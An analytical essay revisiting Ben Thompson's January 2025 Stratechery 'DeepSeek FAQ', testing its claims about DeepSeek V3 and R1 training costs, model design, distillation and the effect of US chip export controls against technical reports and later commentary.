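# Stratechery's "DeepSeek FAQ" of January 2025: its arguments and how they have held up

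## What the FAQ is and why it was written

On Monday 27 January 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson published "DeepSeek FAQ" (the FAQ) on Stratechery, his one-person newsletter about the business of technology. It is about DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. One week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a free, downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. By that Monday, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, was heading for a record one-day loss of market value. Thompson wrote the FAQ for the many people who had never heard of DeepSeek and wanted to know what had happened.

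Thompson began Stratechery in 2013 and has made his living from it since 2014, after interning at Apple and working at Microsoft and the WordPress company Automattic. He wrote it from Taiwan for many years and moved back to the United States in 2025. According to *About*, he publishes one free article and three subscriber-only Daily Updates a week, and his subscribers live in more than 85 countries and include technology executives and venture capitalists. Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery* gave the price as $12 a month and cited an unofficial estimate of over $3 million in revenue for 2020. The podcast Acquired lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google among the people Thompson has interviewed, and describes many of his interviewees as regular readers. So when Thompson wrote in the FAQ about what DeepSeek meant for Nvidia,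 Microsoft, Meta and Google, he could expect their senior executives to see it.

Thompson says he owns no individual shares in companies he covers and takes no consulting work from them. He is best known for "aggregation theory", an account of how companies such as Google and Facebook come to dominate their industries by owning the relationship with users while serving each extra user at almost no cost. Given that theory, it is less surprising that the FAQ ends with the big consumer technology companies among the winners.

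### The terms the argument needs

V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers inside the function that determine its predictions. Its input and output are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token, so processing each token takes far less computation than the model's full size would suggest.

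Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts token after token in a huge body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for V3), and the training software keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, but for inference every time somebody asks the model a question. A model can be cheap to train and expensive to run, or the reverse, and Thompson makes claims about both costs.

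The work is measured in FLOPs and GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication; Thompson puts V3's computation at 333.3 billion FLOPs per token. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.) A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which can provide about 49,000 GPU-hours a day. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 180,000 GPU-hours for every trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on that cluster, and 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole run. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run comes to $5.576 million, the number that caused most of the fuss.

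R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can check its work and start again. This helps most in subjects like mathematics and programming, but it uses a lot more inference because the model has to generate every step token by token. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek built R1 and a related model, R1-Zero, on top of V3. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the training software rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set format, and that no human wrote example solutions for it to imitate.

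DeepSeek describes both V3 and R1 as "open source". Thompson prefers "open weights", which is more accurate. Anyone may download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the models on their own machines, but DeepSeek has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the models from scratch.

The last term is distillation, in which a developer sends a "teacher" model many questions, records the answers, and trains a "student" model on them. DeepSeek does this openly with its own models. It released six small models distilled from R1 and used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Thompson thinks DeepSeek probably also distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms of service forbid it. He concedes that nobody knows this for a fact, but says "it would be odd if they didn't".

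### From V2 to 27 January

Thompson tells the story backwards from R1 and gets one date wrong. He writes that many of the breakthroughs behind V3 came out with the V2 model "last January", meaning January 2024, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites the V2 paper with a preprint number from May 2024. A separate paper from January, by Dai and colleagues, introduced DeepSeekMoE, a way of dividing a model into many small "experts" of which only a few are used for each token. V2 adopted that design and added a method for saving memory during inference. Thompson seems to have confused the two papers. His argument doesn't depend on the date, but the error makes DeepSeek look slower than it was, since V3 followed V2 by less than eight months, not almost a year.

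V3 came out on 26 December 2024. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2024) advertised 60 tokens a second, three times V2's speed, with no price rise until 8 February. The technical report, which gives the GPU-hours and a cost estimate, dates from the same time. Thompson did not write about V3 when it came out. The earliest item in Stratechery's *DeepSeek* archive is from the following month and concerns R1.

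DeepSeek's chatbot app reached the US App Store on 10 January, running on V3. R1 followed on Monday 20 January. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", charged outside developers $2.19 per million output tokens, and released the model under the MIT License, which lets people use it commercially and distill from it. The next day Thompson covered R1 in a Daily Update for subscribers. His list of posts summarizes the piece as being about a Chinese company with a reasoning model like o1, "except that it is actually open". At that point R1 was one story among several for him too, and he moved on to OpenAI's Stargate data-center project and the company's cooling relationship with Microsoft.

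The FAQ appeared during the following days, while DeepSeek's audience was growing. DeepSeek had built R1 into its app and set no limit on free use. OpenAI was charging $200 a month for unlimited use of its o1 models, Jiang noted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*. The DeepSeek app had about a million downloads across Apple's and Google's stores on Friday 24 January and 2.6 million by Monday morning, according to Economy Middle East. That Monday it passed ChatGPT to become the top free app on Apple's US store, Dawn reported in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The same day, President Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

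A follow-up for subscribers, "The OpenAI Critique, Comparative Advantage and Infrastructure, Aggregation Theory and Cheap AI", came out on Tuesday 28 January. Sharp, who co-hosts a podcast with Thompson, summarized one part of it. Several commentators had called DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Sharp objected that the Soviets had not gone on to publish detailed instructions for reaching space. DeepSeek had more or less done the equivalent.

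### Why Thompson thought the reaction mattered more than the facts

The FAQ opens by asking why Thompson has not written about DeepSeek yet. He answers that he has, the Tuesday before, and that he stands by what he wrote. That update mainly argued that reasoning can emerge from reinforcement learning alone and that distillation is powerful. It also touched on the low cost and on the US chip controls. Thompson regrets that these observations were "too localized to the current state of the art in AI". He had not foreseen how the news would affect the wider argument about the United States and China.

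He compares this with an earlier miss. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei announced a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, containing a chip that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had produced on a "7-nanometer" process. The label refers to a generation of chipmaking that was several years behind the best at the time but more advanced than many in Washington had thought China could manage under US restrictions. Thompson was not surprised, and in the FAQ he gives his reasons. SMIC had already made a 7-nanometer chip a year before. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had once shipped such chips in volume using only deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older way of printing circuits, for which SMIC had the machines. Intel had also made equivalent chips this way, but too many were defective for the business to be profitable. A manufacturer that did not much care about waste could therefore be expected to succeed.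 Thompson had made this case at the time, in a Stratechery update of 11 September 2023 whose summary begins with the statement that the chip "shouldn't be a surprise".

He did not predict what US officials would do. In his telling, the phone "totally blindsided" people who did not understand chip production, and the US then dramatically expanded its chip controls, until the Biden administration made chip sales depend on government permission. He probably means the AI Diffusion rules, which he had discussed with subscribers earlier in January 2025. He saw the same thing happening with DeepSeek: specialists could have foreseen the technical result, but the public had assumed it was impossible, and its shock might drive policy. He therefore considered the details of DeepSeek's achievement "less important than the reaction" and the assumptions it exposed.

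The timeline gives him some support. The training cost had been public for a month before the market fell, and very little about V3 was new on 27 January. But Thompson offers no evidence that the phone caused the stricter rules. The order of events fits, since he interviewed the policy analyst Gregory Allen about updated controls on 26 October 2023, some seven weeks after the phone appeared. However, the summary of that interview attributes the change in Washington's thinking to China's response to the first controls and the progress of AI. The arrival of ChatGPT gave officials a reason to tighten the rules even without Huawei's phone.

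The comparison is also looser than Thompson makes it sound. He had expected SMIC's chip but not V3's price, and later in the FAQ he admits that the low costs were "a big surprise for me as well". Some of the shock in January 2025 was therefore a reasonable response to something new, and some of the people who felt it knew the field. Thompson also ranks the reaction above the details, then spends well over half of the article on the details. I don't think this is exactly a contradiction, since explaining a technology is the obvious thing to do when people are panicking because they misunderstand it.

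### What Thompson claims, and how readers took it

The article is written as a conversation in which an imagined reader raises nearly thirty questions and complaints, and Thompson answers each in a few paragraphs. This reader owns Nvidia shares, gets lost in the explanation of V2 ("I'm not sure I understood any of that"), and refuses to believe the training cost even after hearing where the figure comes from. The format lets Thompson define terms whenever a newcomer would need them, but it is weaker as a test of his views because he also decides when the reader stops objecting. For example, the reader brings up a claim by Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips. Thompson replies that he does not know where Wang got the number, guesses at a source, and moves on to chip design without the reader pressing him.

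Four claims run through the answers:

- DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3's final training run is plausible, given the design of the model and the chips that DeepSeek used.
- US chip controls drove DeepSeek's innovations, because its engineers had to work around the limits of the H800, a reduced chip that Nvidia made for China.
- Cheap models hurt companies that sell access to models, Anthropic above all, and cast doubt on Nvidia's growth, while they help companies that put models to use, such as Meta, Amazon and Apple.
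- America should respond with openness and competition instead of more export controls and more regulation of AI.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. Anyone can redo the arithmetic behind the claim about cost. The claim about chip controls depends on a guess about what DeepSeek's engineers would have done with better chips, and Thompson words it as one ("they probably would have used a larger training cluster"). His list of winners and losers is a forecast. His advice to America is a political judgement that does not follow from the other three. Thompson himself says that "the easiest argument to make" supports the opposite conclusion, since a country losing its lead in software has more reason to guard its lead in chips.

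Early reactions were warm, though many came from Thompson's friends. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball and hosts a podcast with Thompson, linked to the FAQ the same day. Gruber (2025) called it "extraordinarily helpful" and told confused readers to start there. He highlighted two passages, one on R1 ending o1's position as the only reasoning model on the market and one on AI models now teaching AI models. Sharp, a colleague of Thompson's, recommended the FAQ for relatives who kept sending worried text messages.

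The security engineer Alec Muffett, who had no such tie, largely agreed with the FAQ and read it as a guide to which parts of the DeepSeek hype to ignore. He was most struck by the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded because of the export controls, not in spite of them. He thought engineers typically treat a shortage as a challenge, and compared this to BitTorrent, the file-sharing system, which gets around slow home upload speeds by pooling many connections. He expected "national security" hawks to disagree.

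## How V3 and R1 were trained, and what $5.576 million covers

Thompson's claim about cost is consistent with the details DeepSeek published about V3's design and training. But the $5.576 million figure covers much less than many people assumed in January 2025, and American companies may have been able to come close to it by then.

### Why V3 needed so little computation

V3 passes each token through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes the token by itself. In an ordinary "dense" model, each token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In all but its first three layers, V3 uses a mixture of experts, which replaces the one big network with 257 small ones (the experts). One expert processes every token, and a router chooses eight of the other 256 for each token. To choose them, the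 router compares the token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it at that point, with a vector for each expert and picks the best matches. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs, with more weight on the closer matches.

Thompson writes that V3's 37 billion active parameters are in "the active expert", as if there were only one. V3 uses nine experts for each token in each of 58 layers, and the router makes a new selection at every layer. Based on the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the active experts account for roughly 23 billion of the 37 billion. Most of the rest are in attention. The error does not affect Thompson's calculations, because he uses the correct total.

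Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which wastes the others and leaves some chips idle. The usual remedy is a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

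*How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives V3's training computation as 250 billion FLOPs per token, against 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama needed about ten times as much arithmetic per token as V3, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that it also took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train. Since Meta used a similar amount of text, the lower arithmetic per token explains most of the difference in training cost.

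The second saving, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory needed to generate text. For every earlier token, attention uses a "key", which determines how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. A model generating text stores these so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads (copies of the mechanism that run side by side), and each uses keys and values 128 numbers long. Without compression, V3 would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. Instead it stores 512 numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 that encode the token's position, for a total of 576, or 57 times fewer. At two bytes per number, the stored numbers for a text of the maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, would take up 9 gigabytes across all the layers instead of 524.

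Many other models already saved memory by sharing keys and values between heads, so DeepSeek's lead over its rivals was smaller than 57 to 1. The compression also requires extra arithmetic when the model generates text. According to *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by the independent research group Epoch AI, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The method mainly makes inference cheaper, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than the $5.576 million training figure.

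DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if a set of numbers includes one very large one, the scale has to stretch to fit it and the small numbers lose precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only the precision of its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which produced errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so they had the software move the running total to a 32-bit format after every 128 products. The router, attention and a few other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision. DeepSeek tested the scheme on two smaller models, with about a trillion tokens of training, and the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit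 version's.

Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one, a method called multi-token prediction. The model may learn more from each token this way, though processing each token takes no less compute. After training, DeepSeek can drop the component that predicts the second token or use it to speed up inference.

### Rebuilding the bill

DeepSeek's accounts for V3 have three entries. The times below assume that all 2,048 chips ran at once.

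| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on the cluster | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 days | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (turning it into a chatbot) | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days | $5.576 million |

At a rent of $3 per GPU-hour instead of the assumed $2, the same work would cost $8.4 million. The main claim to test is therefore the number of GPU-hours, which readers can check by calculating whether 2,048 H800s could have done the work in that time. Thompson gives the figures needed for this calculation and says that it works out, but he doesn't show it.

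He uses a figure of 333.3 billion FLOPs per token, which puts the total for 14.8 trillion tokens at 4.93 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At the top speed he gives for the cluster, 3.97 exaflops (3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), the job would take 1.24 million seconds, or a little over 14 days. His figure per token looks high because it amounts to nine FLOPs per active parameter, while the usual rule is six (two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters). With six, the total is 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and the job takes just under 10 days. With DeepLearning.AI's figure of 250 billion FLOPs per token, it takes about 11 days.

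DeepSeek reported that the run took 54 days, so the cluster needed only 18% to 27% of its top speed, depending on which count is right. That is an ordinary speed, and a figure above 100% would have made DeepSeek's claim impossible. Epoch AI used the rule of six and got 23%, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and thought the better question was why the run had been so expensive. Its answer was that the experts sit on different chips, which must constantly exchange data, even after DeepSeek wrote special code to reduce the delays. In the FAQ, Thompson likewise notes that DeepSeek had "an excess of computing", and explains it by the 20 of each chip's 132 processing units that handled communication. But those units are only 15% of the chip, so they can't account for most of the gap between the cluster's actual and top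 speeds.

One weakness of the test is that nobody outside DeepSeek can count the tokens used in training or the chips that processed them, though anyone can download the model and count its parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the same number of chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not independently confirm that number, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would make the reported efficiency possible on that hardware.

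### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Thompson defended the figure only as the cost of the final run. Many people ignored this and compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on open language models at the research institute Ai2, had objected to such comparisons several weeks before the FAQ, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. AI companies test ideas in many small runs before committing to a big one. Lambert had done about 1,000 runs to settle the post-training of a single model, and guessed that DeepSeek's experiments for V3's main run had used two to four times the reported computation. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add roughly $11 million to $22 million. He also included the cost of owning a large stock of chips,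 the electricity and the salaries of a team with 139 technical authors, and estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion on hardware and had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

These are outsiders' estimates, and the last two are rough. They don't conflict with DeepSeek's number, since 2,048 chips would be about 4% of such a fleet. The final run is the right basis for judging how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3, or what a competitor who already knew the method might spend to repeat it. Lambert's annual figure is a better guide to the cost of becoming a company that can develop such a method.

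### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Within days of the FAQ, Dario Amodei argued that the low cost, which had surprised Thompson, was in line with the normal trend. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and which the FAQ had singled out as a likely loser, and he was campaigning for tighter chip controls. But he didn't dispute the $5.576 million. His argument, as set out by Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, goes like this:

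1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about four times a year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, for "a few $10M's". An equally good model should by now cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it behind by a factor of about two, meaning that a model of V3's quality should need only half the spending.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost about eight times less than the American models of a year before, and V3's cost was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

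The conclusion depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei wouldn't give. V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, which is eight times $5.576 million, and more expensive if Sonnet cost less. The fourfold yearly rate is also Amodei's guess. A 2020 paper by his team had found a rate of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms alone, which he thought was out of date and too narrow. At that rate, steps 2 and 3 would predict only about a threefold saving, and V3 would have beaten the trend easily.

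Still, Amodei's main point holds even if his estimates are off by a fair amount. A fivefold or tenfold fall in cost within a year is far smaller than the one implied by the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Epoch AI, which had no model to sell, also guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. To Amodei, what was new was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost. If he is right, Thompson was correct that the price was plausible but overstated how much it broke with the past.

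### How R1-Zero learned to reason

V3 was the expensive part. To turn it into R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, which grades a model's answers against each other. The software gives the model a question with a known answer and collects several attempts. Each attempt earns a reward *r* for a correct answer and the right format. The software then calculates a score, called the advantage:

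advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times, always in the right format, and gets it right once. The rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If the model had got three out of four right, each correct attempt would have scored only +0.58, so a correct attempt counts for more when it is rare. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. It therefore learns most from problems it can solve only some of the time.

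In the real run, the model made 16 attempts at each question. Each step used 32 questions and there were 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million attempts in all. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. DeepSeek avoided that extra computation by comparing attempts with each other. It also avoided using an AI model to judge answers to reasoning problems, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Instead, it checked mathematics with simple rules and code with test cases.

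In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that Thompson read, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final score is 77.9% in both the revised version and the peer-reviewed one, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The score reached 86.7% when the model answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer.

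The answers also grew longer, and R1-Zero began to go back over its work. In one attempt it interrupted an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek took this as evidence that the model had taught itself to reconsider. In its own data, though, the change looks gradual, with words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" becoming five to seven times as common over the whole run. "Wait" itself became much more frequent only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Scores and answer lengths jumped at that point, so the higher limit could explain at least part of the late change.

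V3 had also seen plenty of reasoning before this training began. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that the base model's training text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened habits V3 had picked up from human writing (and perhaps from AI writing) more than it created new ones. Thompson's point that reasoning can emerge from reinforcement learning alone is right about this stage of training, but V3 had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

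### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These started as correct R1-Zero answers, which people and V3 rewrote in a conversational style.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for sticking to one language.
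3. It fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest were tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The extra work did little to improve R1's mathematics. Guo and colleagues report that its AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage and finished at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. On the Chinese high school olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. The gains were in usability. On a test of following instructions exactly, the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. DeepSeek also warns that R1's lifelike way of thinking aloud mostly reflects its engineers' choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

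Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering, since it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. A reader in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that he had overlooked R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered significantly more important than R1. The scores support this objection, because R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability.

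DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, data preparation for $10,000 and R1 for $82,000. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about $1 million. The $294,000 excludes trial runs, including earlier experiments on a smaller model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total for the final runs of all three models to about $5.87 million.

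### Did DeepSeek distill American models?

Thompson suspected so because distillation works and is hard to stop.

DeepSeek's fullest reply is in the same appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. The company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of that training. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Lambert had already written in Interconnects that so much of ChatGPT's output was on the web that deliberate copying had become harder to prove, and that a developer might prefer to keep that output if it improved the model.

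DeepSeek's statement is about the base model, so it does not settle where all of the later fine-tuning examples came from. DeepSeek reused some of the examples it had made for V3 when it trained R1. If DeepSeek did copy American models on purpose, it more likely did so in these examples than in R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed o1's users the final answer but hid the full chain of steps, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected those steps and trained on them. R1-Zero's training also needed no teacher model, only questions with answers that a program could check.

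Within days of the FAQ, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and it repeated the charge to Congress in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Both companies can see their own account records, so they are better informed than Thompson was, but they are also DeepSeek's competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect those records. Evidence about accounts in 2026 also would not show how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 more than a year earlier. Amodei had good reason to raise the matter in January 2025, but he wrote that he was taking no position on it and would take DeepSeek at its word about how it trained the models.

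Thompson's guess is therefore partly confirmed, because V3 probably learned something from OpenAI's models through the web. No one has yet proven that DeepSeek also deliberately used OpenAI's models to train V3 or R1.

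## Whether US chip controls drove DeepSeek's innovations

Thompson thought DeepSeek had become so efficient because the United States would not let it buy the best chips. The controls kept DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's H100, so it used H800s, which exchange data more slowly. A model as large as V3 has to run on many chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data. DeepSeek's engineers therefore set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800 to manage communication between chips, and programmed them in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Thompson called this "an insane level of optimization" that "only makes sense if you are using H800s". He thought that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have trained on a bigger cluster and skipped most of this work.

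The argument that US chip controls drove DeepSeek's innovations partly holds up. The controls affected how DeepSeek moved data between chips, and probably how many chips it used, but they had much less to do with why V3 was cheap.

### What the H800 lacked

The FAQ blames a lack of "memory bandwidth", which normally means the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. But Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek had a version of the H800 whose memory was as fast as the H100's. The plug-in card version had memory about 40% slower, according to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*. In DeepSeek's version, Nvidia had slowed NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. It had also cut back 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models.

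Thompson gets this right a few lines later, when he refers to bandwidth between chips. But the slip leads him to credit the controls with too much. He says that "a huge number" of the innovations he has just explained were about overcoming the H800's limits. He rated multi-head latent attention highest, but that method saves memory, and DeepSeek's H800s had as much memory as H100s, running at the same speed.

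The 20 processing units did handle communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, four experts to a chip. At every layer, each token's data had to travel to the chips that held its eight chosen experts, and the results had to come back. This communication took about as long as the computation, so to avoid doing one after the other, DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips work on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. Meanwhile, the 20 units sent data to other servers, passed incoming data to the right chip over NVLink, and added up the experts' results on the way back.

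Thompson writes that this was "actually impossible to do in CUDA", Nvidia's programming platform, and that the engineers "had to drop down to PTX". But PTX is part of CUDA. Nvidia's compiler translates CUDA programs into PTX, and programmers can also write PTX instructions directly into a CUDA program. DeepSeek used custom PTX instructions for a fairly narrow purpose, to make the communication code use less of the chip's shared cache and interfere less with the other units. This was skilled work, but DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

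It's also doubtful that the work only made sense on H800s. Much of the traffic ran between servers over a network called InfiniBand, where each chip could send 50 gigabytes per second. Within a server, an H800 could send 200 over NVLink (the 400 figure counts both directions). DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. A token's data crossed InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink distributed it from there. With H100s and the same InfiniBand network, NVLink would have been nine times as fast as InfiniBand instead of four times, so the restriction would have been at least as useful.

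The H800's slower NVLink did rule out another technique, splitting a single matrix multiplication across the chips in a server, which then have to exchange partial results constantly. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided this in training because the slower NVLink made it inefficient. They also present the restriction on servers as an adaptation to the H800, so DeepSeek's own account supports Thompson's argument more than the numbers do.

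A bigger problem with the argument is that even a perfect workaround for slow links would only have made an H800 as good as an H100. It could not explain V3's biggest saving, which came from the mixture of experts. Slow links are a reason to avoid that design, because sending tokens to experts creates most of the traffic. The design was not a Chinese answer to sanctions either, and Thompson himself mentions that people believed GPT-4 to be a mixture of experts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American labs had been using 8-bit training for some time.

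### Were the chips legal, and how many were there?

Thompson answers "Nope" to the question of whether DeepSeek violated the chip ban, saying the ban covered H100s but not H800s. The first rules, in October 2022, did allow the H800, but as Amodei points out, the United States banned it in October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out. The controls restrict sales and exports, not the use of chips a company already has, so DeepSeek's H800s were legal if they reached China before the ban. Amodei thought they probably had, and Nvidia described DeepSeek's advances as "fully export control compliant". Later in the FAQ, Thompson is more careful and says only that legal chips seem "likely".

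DeepSeek had more chips than the 2,048 in V3's cluster, and the argument over how many more began with a misquoted estimate. In November 2024 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, repeated the figure as Patel's "best guess". By January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI was giving the figure as 50,000 H100s, which US controls had always barred Nvidia from selling to China. In a CNBC interview, Fortune (2025) reported, Wang accused DeepSeek of violating the controls, and Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of it. Amodei also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, then corrected this in a footnote to his essay.

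Thompson guessed, probably correctly, that Wang took his number from Patel's post and overlooked the difference between Hoppers and H100s. Four days after the FAQ, Patel and colleagues wrote that 50,000 Hoppers was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order, and that it shared its chips with High-Flyer. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, an older model, in 2021, before there were any controls.

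Patel and colleagues' estimate also includes 10,000 H100s. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. This is slightly too strong, since Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to them, and Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips legally in other countries. But Patel's team also said DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers. If their estimate is right, "Nope" is a fair answer about V3 but not about the company as a whole.

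The estimate may have been too high, though. In July 2026 the Chinese news outlet Yicai obtained minutes of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that summer, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in early 2025, unless most of those belonged to High-Flyer. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify the version that circulated online. But in a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026), sources said Liang had postponed a new fundraising round partly out of frustration with online reports about his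 comments.

### Would better chips have made DeepSeek less efficient?

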